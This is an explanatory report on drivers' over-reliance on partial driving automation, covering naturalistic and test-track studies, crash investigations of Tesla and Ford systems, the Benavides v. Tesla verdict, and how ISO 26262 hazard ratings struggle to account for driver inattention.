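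*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed about 600 regular users of systems from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla. In all three groups, users also reported being more likely to do things other than driving when the system was on. The survey left out owners who had tried the system, distrusted it and stopped using it, so it probably overstates over-reliance among all owners.

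### Drivers who do step in

Drivers supervising partial automation intervene often, though studies of distraction can give the opposite impression. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of Level 2 systems switching off, from 364 drivers in everyday traffic. They excluded planned actions such as turning or stopping at a red light, which left 6,206 cases in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle.

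When drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. They did not necessarily foresee a failure, because the median lead was 0.08 seconds and pressing the brake is a common way to switch the system off.

The danger also does not end as soon as the driver steps in. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Some delay is expected because brakes take time to act, and Wang and Zhou point out that their data do not show what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

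The larger problem is that every recording contains a takeover, so drivers who should have intervened but did not are missing unless the system switched off for another reason. Wang and Zhou state that calculating the probability of a takeover would require continuous recordings of driving. Many recordings also came from volunteers in a community around openpilot, software that can record or control a car's driver assistance. These volunteers may know far more about such systems than the average owner.

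Takeover times don't fill this gap. Wang and Zhou cite a study in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency, and a review of 129 studies in which the time depended on urgency, the type of warning and what else the driver was doing. Most such experiments begin with a request to take over. In a silent Level 2 failure, the driver has to notice the problem first, and a driver who never notices has no takeover time to measure. The same objection applies to the older reaction times behind the US government's lane centring ratings.

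Some evidence suggests that automation makes drivers *more* attentive. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* tested people before and after a period of everyday driving with Level 2 automation. It used a detection response task, in which people respond to a simple signal while driving, and slower or missed responses indicate a higher mental workload. Workload was higher with automation than without it. The researchers suggest that drivers may pay more attention to their surroundings when they supervise a system. But a higher workload could also mean that they are working out what the car is doing, and people who know they are being tested tend to behave more carefully than usual.

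The Boston trial offers some support for the idea that drivers start out cautious. In the first fortnight, groups A and B did fewer other tasks when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Experience may also correct mistaken beliefs. In BMW's study, only one of the seven regular users thought the system was responsible for driving, compared with seven of the 11 novices. But BMW did not follow anyone over time, so the regular users may have understood such systems better from the start.

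The car's design may also affect how much drivers over-rely on automation. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners whose cars let them steer a little without switching the system off were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The owners were predicting their own behavior, and those who like to steer may have chosen such cars.

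### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

If over-reliance were common and dangerous, it might show up in crash statistics. So far, researchers have found no convincing change in either direction.

In the most careful analysis, *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) compared police-reported crashes per mile in 17 US states for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini models from 2013 to 2017. She counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent, on the motorways and similar roads where people mainly use it.

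The Nissan results initially appeared to show a safety benefit. Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, and those that also had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, had 62% fewer.

Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use ProPILOT Assist, whose lane centring works below 37 mph only behind another vehicle. The apparent benefit was just as large on these roads, so the system was probably not the cause. One possible explanation is that cars with the system were more likely to have good headlights. IIHS (2024) reported that the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark.

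For the BMW and Mini models, Cicchino found no significant effect on lane departure crashes. She could not analyse rear-end crashes because the cars with partial automation also had a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, had already studied insurance claims for the same cars. Cars with emergency braking and collision warnings had fewer claims for damage to other people's property, by 8% for Nissan and 13% for BMW. Adding partial automation did not significantly reduce claims further for either make. For more recent cars, Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) gives HLDI's latest estimate for emergency braking as 13% fewer property damage claims. Unlike partial automation, emergency braking acts only in an emergency and gives the driver little reason to stop watching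 the road.

These studies show whether a car had partial automation, but not whether it was on. This could hide harm as easily as benefit. If drivers used a system for 10% of their miles and it raised their crash rate by 20% during those miles, the car's overall crash rate would rise by only 2%, which would be very hard to detect.

Comparing miles driven with the system on and off avoids this problem but creates another, because drivers choose where to use the system. Cicchino notes that interstates carried 26% of US traffic in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, so their crash rate per mile was less than a third of the rate on other roads. A system that had no effect but was used only on interstates would appear to prevent two out of three crashes. She cites Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's published figures for freeway driving and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were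 closer than the company had reported.

Comparisons on the same kind of road are fairer. Cicchino cites a study by Leslie and colleagues that found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, the company's hands-free Level 2 system. In another study she cites, hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. The system could be reducing hard braking, but drivers may also switch it off when they see trouble ahead, so that the hard braking counts as manual driving.

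The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal collisions from 2024 in which Ford's hands-free system was on. The collisions show that driver supervision can fail completely, but individual crashes don't show how often this happens.

### From these studies to a controllability class

To calculate a controllability percentage, we need to know how many drivers faced the same dangerous event and how many of them avoided harm. Three of the experiments provide both numbers. For each, the table also gives a 95% confidence interval, which is the range in which the true percentage could plausibly lie given the number of participants, and the ISO 26262 classes that this range covers.

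| Study | Event | Drivers who avoided it | Plausible range | Possible class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues | Object revealed ahead, test track | At most 55 of 76 (72%) | 61% to 82% | C3 |
| Nkusi and colleagues | Barrier ahead, fifth simulator drive | 42 of 45 (93%) | 82% to 99% | C2 or C3 |
| Witt and colleagues | Sideways drift, real traffic, attentive drivers | 18 of 18 (100%) | 81% to 100% | C1, C2 or C3 |

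Each of these percentages applies to one event, at one speed, with one kind of participant, not to partial automation in general. In the Volvo and Munich experiments, the car also failed to respond to something in the road, which is closer to a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448 than to a malfunction. An analyst rating a loss of power to lane centring could use the BMW result, but only for attentive drivers.

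The Boston trial's figures for how often drivers were busy with something else can put the same model of car in different controllability classes, depending on the group chosen. Suppose that 99% of attentive drivers would control a failure, and that 70% of busy drivers would. Group A was busy for 5.7% of the time in its first fortnight with Pilot Assist, which gives an overall controllability of about 97%, or C2. Group C was busy for 33.7% of the time in its second fortnight, which gives about 89%, or C3.

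The 70% in this calculation is invented, because none of these studies measured how often a driver who is eating or typing catches a silent failure on a motorway. A real estimate would have to account for how long each glance away lasts, whether drivers look away mainly when the road is easy, and people like those in Volvo's experiment, who were watching and still did not act.

Warnings per mile, survey answers and insurance claims can't provide the figure either. Crash rates depend on both how often the system fails and how often drivers fail to correct it, so a low rate could mean that drivers are vigilant or that they seldom need to intervene.

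A trial that measured controllability directly would have to let people use the car for weeks and then stage a failure without warning. Nkusi and colleagues argue that single-session tests are not enough. Each participant can be surprised only once, because anyone who has experienced a failure will be watching for the next. A C1 rating needs 299 successes to support it, so the trial would require 299 people, each of whom had driven the car for weeks.

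## What have crash investigations found about reliance on automation?

US investigators have repeatedly linked fatal crashes to drivers who relied too much on partial automation that was working as designed. Their findings can't be used to calculate the missing controllability percentages, because they cover only drivers who failed to avoid a crash. But investigators often know what the car did and where the driver was looking, so their reports show what a hazard analysis would have had to assume about drivers.

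Two agencies conduct most of the crash investigations. The NTSB determines the probable cause of individual crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot require them. NHTSA regulates vehicles, looks for safety defects across whole models, and can require recalls.

### Williston and Mountain View

NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes a crash on a highway near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A truck turned across the path of a Tesla Model S, and the car struck the truck's trailer. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was controlling the car's speed and steering. The driver, Joshua Brown, had last used the controls almost two minutes earlier, when he set the cruising speed to 74 mph (119 km/h). Neither he nor Autopilot slowed the car, and he died in the crash.

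Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of Brown's trip and detected force from his hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time.

The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation" as probable causes. It also blamed Autopilot's "operational design". According to Fortune (2017), the agency objected that drivers could go for long periods without steering or watching the road, contrary to Tesla's own warnings.

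CarAdvice's *Fatal Tesla Autopilot crash due to ‘over-reliance on automation, lack of safeguards’* explains that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise a truck crossing from a side road. NHTSA's own investigation found no defect. Popular Science's *Tesla’s fatal crash can’t be blamed on software errors* reported that NHTSA noted the car's automatic emergency braking was meant for rear-end collisions and might not work when another vehicle crossed its path.

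An analysis under ISO 26262 would therefore have left this crash out. Tesla intended Autopilot for motorways. To foresee the crash, analysts would have had to assume that people would also use it on roads with junctions, and that some would stop watching the road long enough to miss a turning truck. ISO 21448 would class the choice of road as direct misuse and the inattention as indirect misuse, but its first version came out three years after the crash. Still, the choice of road was easy to foresee, because the car let drivers activate Autopilot on such roads.

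After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to prevent their systems from operating in conditions they were not designed for and to better detect whether the driver was engaged. In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a crash attenuator, a cushion that protects cars from the end of a barrier, in Mountain View, California. The NTSB's report on that crash is *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). The driver had been playing a game on his phone, which the agency later called a clear example of intentional misuse.

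### Two Ford crashes with a camera on the driver

Ford's BlueCruise has both safeguards the NTSB had asked for. Its hands-free mode works only on motorways Ford has approved, and a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze. Even so, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in this mode hit stationary vehicles within nine days in early 2024. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes.

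The first was in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 pm on 24 February. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the centre screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

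The car had warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but its monitoring system classed him as attentive in the final five seconds. The system gave a warning only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road normally restarted the count. A driver could therefore alternate indefinitely between 4.9 seconds looking at the screen and 0.2 seconds looking at the road without a warning, while watching the road only 4% of the time.

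The second crash was in Philadelphia at 3:16 am on 3 March. The Ford was travelling at about 72 mph (116 km/h) through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when it hit a car that had stopped behind a broken-down vehicle. Both stopped drivers died. The NTSB estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was roughly twice the legal standard for impairment. The monitoring system recorded her as looking at the road for the last five seconds before the crash, but its camera had also photographed her holding what appeared to be a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

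Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen, because the camera could not detect anything between the top of the wheel and the road.

The NTSB found that over-reliance contributed to the distraction in both crashes. It inferred this because it could not interview either Ford driver. For San Antonio, it relied on the driver's glances, the earlier warnings, and signs that he understood the system. These are good evidence that he was not supervising, but a driver looking for a charging station might have looked at the screen too often in an ordinary car. In the Philadelphia crash, over-reliance is even harder to separate from the effects of alcohol, and the NTSB attributed the driver's disengagement only "at least partially" to the automation.

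The agency found no pre-existing mechanical defect in either car. According to KTVZ, a Ford spokesperson said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". However, one module failed to record the San Antonio crash for reasons the NTSB could not determine, so investigators do not know whether the car's sensors detected the Honda.

### A design that needs an attentive driver

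Ford designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h) unless its sensors have previously detected them moving. Ford told the NTSB that the sensors are more likely to misidentify a sign or a bridge as a car at long range, and that unnecessary sudden braking could endanger the traffic behind.

Ignoring stationary vehicles is a reasonable choice if the driver is watching the road. She can brake for a stopped car herself, while the driver behind may have little time to react if her car brakes for no apparent reason. If she is not watching, the car has only its automatic emergency braking. That system has no such speed limit, but Ford said it would not expect current versions to respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. The decision to ignore stationary vehicles therefore depended on an assumption about controllability, which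 mattered even when every part worked as designed.

The two crashes closely resemble ISO 21448's example of a Level 2 system with one insufficiency in sensing the road and one in monitoring the driver. Ford had already decided how the cruise control should treat a stopped car on a motorway, so its analysts did not have to imagine that scenario. To anticipate the crashes, they would also have had to make the easily foreseeable assumption that a driver might divide attention between the road and the navigation screen, or hold a phone where the camera could not see it.

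Fewer drivers are drunk, speeding and using a phone at once, and ISO 26262 assumes that the driver is fit to drive and obeys the law. But analysts only needed to assume that some drivers would appear to be looking ahead and still fail to respond.

They could have considered speed separately. At 71 mph, the stopped car in Philadelphia was in view for about five seconds, assuming no other vehicle was in the way. At 45 mph, it would have been in view for almost eight. Ford offered a function that adjusts the cruising speed to the speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. Even with it on, they could choose a speed up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB named Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as a contributing cause of the Philadelphia crash.

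### NHTSA's review of 956 Autopilot crashes

A few fatal crashes might be exceptional, but NHTSA has looked for patterns across a larger number. It began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had crashed at scenes where police or other emergency services were at work. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

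NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) set aside 489 of 956 crashes, for example because Autopilot was off, another vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. The other 467 fell into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road and left the road | 145 |
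| The driver switched off the steering function, apparently by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 109 of these crashes in which investigators could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight.

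Most drivers did little in that time. In the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet they had passed Autopilot's checks for driver engagement.

This is strong evidence that many of these drivers were not watching the road, but weaker evidence that automation was the reason. NHTSA did not compare the crashes with similar ones in manually driven cars, whose drivers also brake late when distracted. The review also gives no crash rate. Tesla received few automatic reports of crashes in which airbags or similar devices had not deployed, and only 18% of crashes reported to US police involve airbag deployment.

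NHTSA's case against Autopilot's design rests partly on comparing it with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for letting drivers use its system very freely with only weak checks on them. It also criticised the name "Autopilot", which might suggest that the driver is not in control. Other manufacturers generally used words such as "assist" or "team".

### Switching off the steering by accident

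The 111 crashes involving accidental disengagement most resemble the motorway example, in which lane centring stops but cruise control continues. If a Tesla driver turned the wheel with enough force, Autopilot's steering function switched off while the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering function switched off.

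Again, no fault in the car was needed. It responded as designed to a force on the wheel, but the driver apparently had not meant to take over. To foresee these crashes, analysts would have had to assume that a driver could take back the steering without knowing it. This would come under "improper transition of control" in the government's earlier study of lane centring, which the researchers rated only ASIL B for an engaged driver.

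A different design could have made the mistake less dangerous. In the other manufacturers' cars that NHTSA tested, lane centring paused while the driver steered, then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

NHTSA concluded that the pattern of avoidable frontal crashes justified finding a safety defect in the cars. A car can therefore have a defect under US safety law without having a fault as ISO 26262 defines it.

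### The recall, and whether it worked

After discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars on 12 December 2023, under the official subject "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". The remedy was a software update with more effective warnings, measures to reduce mode confusion, and checks for drivers using the steering function away from motorways. Teslarati reported that drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could eventually lose access to the function.

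NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, as having received the software update. This figure does not measure whether their drivers have become more attentive.

On the day NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation, it opened another to evaluate the update, including how well it dealt with misuse and mode confusion (NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024)). According to Quartz, the agency was concerned about crashes involving updated cars and about the results of its own preliminary tests.

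The agency has also been investigating Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that can handle junctions and city streets. The 489 crashes the agency set aside in the Autopilot review included 75 with a test version of this system, one of them fatal. In 2026, the agency upgraded an inquiry into how the system performs in reduced visibility to an engineering analysis, which Electrek describes as the step that typically precedes a recall. The Autopilot investigation also went through this stage.

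### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla.

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash because his foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot in another crash, in which a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. That driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

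In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claim that the car had a manufacturing defect, meaning that it differed from its intended design, as Stempel reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025). She let the jury consider whether the design itself was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings. The distinction between manufacturing and design defects resembles the one between a malfunction under ISO 26262 and a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, although courts and safety engineers apply different tests.

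In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and it awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla (Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025)). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The total against Tesla was therefore about $243 million. Some reports put the verdict at $329 million because they included McGee's share of the compensation. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

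A jury had earlier cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver in that case had been drinking, and the claim did not come from a third party. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that Benavides and Angulo, by contrast, had no part in the decision to rely on Autopilot.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision (Insurance Journal (2026)). The case then went to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where it was still pending in July 2026.

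That month, several outside groups filed arguments supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to holding manufacturers liable for omitting features that are not industry standard. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million.

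### Is it enough to warn the driver?

Tesla and Ford both told drivers that the driver remained responsible. According to Quimbee, Tesla pointed in the Benavides case to its owner's manual and to on-screen messages that told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Ford's manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times.

The NTSB accepts part of this argument. It found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in the Ford crashes or in its earlier Level 2 investigations. But this finding also suggests that warnings are a weak safeguard, since drivers who knew what a system could do still stopped supervising it. Volvo's test-track experiment supports this, since instructions did not prevent crashes there either.

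Drivers also could not always learn what they most needed to know from the warnings. Ford's manual did not mention that the cruise control would not respond to stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. In the Benavides case, the judge thought that drivers might find it hard to learn about Autopilot's risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen.

How much a manufacturer could have foreseen also depends on the date. At the time of the Williston crash, Tesla could say that no US investigation had yet examined a fatal crash with partial automation. But the NTSB published its Williston findings 19 months before the Benavides crash, which also involved a driver who relied on Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic. Ford built its cars later still, when phone use and long glances away from the road were well-known problems.

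Even when a manufacturer can foresee misuse, how much it must do about it remains an open question. No design can stop every driver from looking away, and investigators who know how a crash happened can easily overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand. But some of the measures at issue were modest. Other manufacturers already let drivers steer while lane centring stayed on, and Ford could have required more than a 0.2-second glance before its system treated a driver as attentive again.

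The jury treated McGee's responsibility and the foreseeability of his mistake as separate questions. It assigned him two thirds of the blame but still held Tesla liable for a design that made his mistake more likely.

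## Why is over-reliance hard to score as a hazard?

Over-reliance is hard to score because it is not a hazard under ISO 26262 and because analysts can count it in two places with different results. It also changes with the car's reliability and the driver's experience, and analysts have to rate drivers' behaviour before anyone has bought the car.

### No malfunction, no hazard

If lane centring is working perfectly but the driver has stopped watching the road, analysts who follow ISO 26262 have no malfunction to record. Other definitions of "hazard" give different results. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the definitions from the two ISO standards, and Brewer and colleagues give the definition from STPA, the method that treats a crash as a failure of control.

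| Source of the definition | What counts as a hazard | Is it a hazard if the car steers correctly while the driver reads? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour | No, because nothing has malfunctioned |
| ISO 21448 | A potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle | Not until the car does something dangerous |
| STPA | A state or set of conditions that leads to a loss when it meets particular adverse conditions in the environment | Yes, if the analysts include the driver in the system |

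Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, describe driver complacency as a new type of hazard. They accept that analysts could call it foreseeable misuse, but think this may be too simple. Automation can also erode a driver's skill, which makes driving less safe even without a malfunction or misuse. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of the automation levels, adds that people who rarely take control may never acquire the skill.

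A driver might supervise lane centring for two years exactly as the manual instructs, then turn the wheel too far when it cuts out on a bend. She notices the cutout at once and has not misused the system, but she is out of practice at steering. Analysts could account for this error under controllability, but only if they consider lost skill as well as lost attention.

Over-reliance does not need its own line in the analysis when rating a single fault. Inattention alone injures nobody. It makes other dangers worse, and the controllability rating is meant to account for that.

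Engineers derive safety goals from hazards, so if over-reliance is not a hazard, the analysis will not produce a goal such as "the car must not keep steering for a driver who has stopped supervising". Analysts also rate each hazard separately. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to examine how the risks from unrelated hazards are connected, or to add them up. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding them up. Inattention can worsen every hazard in the US lane centring study, along with errors that involve no fault, so one change in drivers' habits can raise many risks at once.

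The STPA definition has a drawback too. A driver who checks a mirror is not watching the road ahead, so analysts have to decide when looking away becomes a hazard. STPA does not provide a rating either.

### Poor controllability or a driving situation?

Analysts who account for inattention have to choose which factor to score it under. Brewer and colleagues put it under controllability. They left the level of automation out of their list of driving scenarios because it may be intrinsic to the car's design. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) interprets the "operational situations" in ISO 26262 as covering both intended use and foreseeable misuse. On that reading, driving while inattentive is a situation with its own exposure class.

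The table shows three ways to rate a failure that could kill someone (S3).

| Assumption | Exposure | Controllability | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every driver is watching | E4 | C1 | ASIL B |
| Inattentive driving is a separate situation that takes up 1% to 10% of operating time | E3 | C3 | ASIL C |
| No driver is watching | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |

For a mixture of drivers, the two ways of counting should give the same result, as they did for tailgating. With partial automation they often do not, because the percentages are shares of different totals. Exposure is a share of the car's total operating time, while studies such as the Boston trial report distraction as a share of the time the system is on.

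Suppose lane centring is on for 30% of a car's operating time, drivers are inattentive for 20% of that time, and every attentive driver would control a failure but no inattentive driver would. If analysts treat inattentive use as the situation, exposure is 6% of operating time (E3). No driver in that situation would control the failure (C3), so the rating is ASIL C. If they treat all use of lane centring as the situation, exposure is 30% (E4). One driver in five would fail to control the failure, which is still C3, so the rating is ASIL D.

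The difference comes from rounding. Both 30% and 20% fall in the top class of their own scale, but their product falls one class lower. Under the same assumptions, if the system is on for more than 10% of operating time, counting inattention under exposure never gives a higher rating than counting it under controllability, and often gives a lower one. A manufacturer that wants a lower rating therefore has a reason to count inattention under exposure.

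Analysts can also count the rarity of inattention twice. They might assign E3 because inattentive driving is uncommon, then judge controllability by an average driver who is mostly attentive. This gives C1 and a rating of ASIL A, which is lower than the rating for a driver who never looks away.

The exposure rating also depends on the scale used. Annex B of Part 3 lets analysts rate exposure by how often a situation occurs instead of by time, and a situation that occurs on almost every drive is E4. Many drivers look away for a while on almost every drive, so their inattention would be E4 on this scale. The scale based on time fits a sudden loss of lane centring better, because the failure has to coincide with the inattention.

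Inattention probably fits better under controllability than under exposure. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) describes a catalogue in which the German car industry association, the VDA, lists exposure classes for typical driving situations, based on statistical data. A shared catalogue makes sense for wet roads, because rainfall does not depend on the system under analysis. How much drivers look away does depend on that system, so counting inattention as a situation makes it easy to overlook that the design may have caused it.

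### When better automation means less attention

A controllability class treats the driver's ability to cope as fixed, but with partial automation that ability may depend on how often the driver has to intervene.

In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) discuss this problem for safety drivers, who supervise self-driving prototypes. The risk depends on the automation's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the safety driver does not correct. Koopman and Osyk argue that safety drivers' performance varies nonlinearly with the failure rate, so supervision can become harder as the automation improves. They suggest that a similar analysis could apply to advanced production cars that still need a driver.

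The figures in the next table are invented, but they show how this could work.

| Version of the system | Takeovers needed per hour | Share that drivers miss | Missed takeovers per hour | Average time between missed takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 | 1,000 hours |
| Improved | 0.01 | 30% | 0.003 | 333 hours |
| Mature | 0.001 | 30% | 0.0003 | 3,333 hours |

The improved version requires a takeover a tenth as often as the early one, but drivers miss thirty times as large a share of takeovers, so it is three times as dangerous. It would be safer than the early version only if drivers missed fewer than 10% of takeovers. The mature version requires a takeover a tenth as often as the improved one, and drivers are no less attentive, so the risk falls.

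Inattention can cancel out better automation only up to a point, because drivers can't miss more than 100% of takeovers. A system that needs help less than once in 1,000 hours will have fewer missed takeovers than the early version even if the driver misses every one. The danger in this example is therefore greatest in the middle, where the car is good enough for people to stop watching but still needs them to take over fairly often.

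The real relationship could be quite different. The 30% is close to the share of drivers who crashed in Volvo's test-track experiment, but the 1% is a guess, and Volvo did not vary how often drivers had to intervene. If developers fix the common and easy problems first, the remaining takeovers may also be harder for drivers.

#### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operators the tasks that could not be automated. The operators also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. They need skills that fade without practice, and they have to stay alert while almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment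 in training, because their operators rarely have to act.

Car owners usually get much less support than plant operators. Brewer and colleagues list measures that employers use to keep operators alert, such as several people on duty, regular conversations with colleagues and supervisor visits. They doubt that these measures could apply to private motorists under current law. *Unsafe At Any Level* adds that a Level 2 driver must also decide when it is appropriate to use the system, although much of what the driver needs to know is hidden.

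Some experiments support the link between reliability and attention. In the Munich simulator study, drivers whose system regularly asked them to take over reacted faster to a silent failure, although differences between the groups may explain part of this. In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), participants looked at a game display more often during drives without automation errors. But that study tested Level 3 automation, where drivers are allowed to look away from the road, and the errors may have interrupted the game.

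Liu and Hiraoka (2018), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, base their driver model partly on risk homeostasis, a disputed theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive at a level they accept. Applied to the table, the theory would predict that drivers of the improved version relax until they miss 10% of takeovers, which leaves the total risk unchanged. Under the theory, the risk rises only if drivers also underestimate it, as they do when they over-trust the system.

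#### How a better camera can change the rating of a power supply

The link between reliability and attention complicates ISO 26262 ratings, because improving one part of the car can change the controllability of a fault in another.

Suppose engineers improve the camera software so that lane centring rarely loses the lane. Drivers relax, and the share who would fail to control a loss of power rises from just under 1% to 30%. The controllability of a power failure then goes from C1 to C3, which raises the rating from ASIL B to ASIL D, even though the power supply is the same.

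The effect on risk could be large. If the hardware only just meets the 2011 edition's ASIL B target of 100 dangerous failures per billion hours, drivers would have failed to control about one of those failures before the camera improved and would fail to control 30 afterwards. Improving the hardware to the ASIL D target of 10 failures per billion hours would reduce that figure to three, still higher than before the camera improved.

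### A rating made before anyone relies on the car

Analysts rate hazards in the concept phase, before the car has any owners. In the Boston trial, within a month, two of the three groups became much more distracted with the system on, although the data were limited.

Analysts must therefore decide whether to base the rating on drivers' behavior in the first week of ownership or in the second year. Using the period when drivers are least attentive is the safest choice, and it fits the rule that a hazard is given the highest ASIL it receives in any driving situation. But a manufacturer with a new system has no data from the second year of ownership.

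According to Koopman and Widen, the car industry in practice presumes that a vehicle is safe when it goes into series production, and treats any safety defect found later as a mistake in development or manufacturing. This makes sense for a badly designed circuit board, which is in the car when it is sold. But over-reliance may develop only months later, as the owner gets used to the car, even though the car hasn't changed.

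Software updates can change the car as well. Brewer and colleagues list several settings that designers can adjust without new hardware:

- how far the car may drift within its lane before the system reacts
- how quickly the steering force builds up and fades
- how strongly the system can correct the car's path
- how long the driver may let go of the wheel before a warning.

They expected designers to adjust such settings in new releases based on feedback from owners and dealers. Owners are more likely to complain about abrupt corrections than about smooth ones. But Brewer and colleagues warn that early, smooth corrections can encourage complacency, so an update that smooths corrections to make the car more pleasant could also make drivers less attentive.

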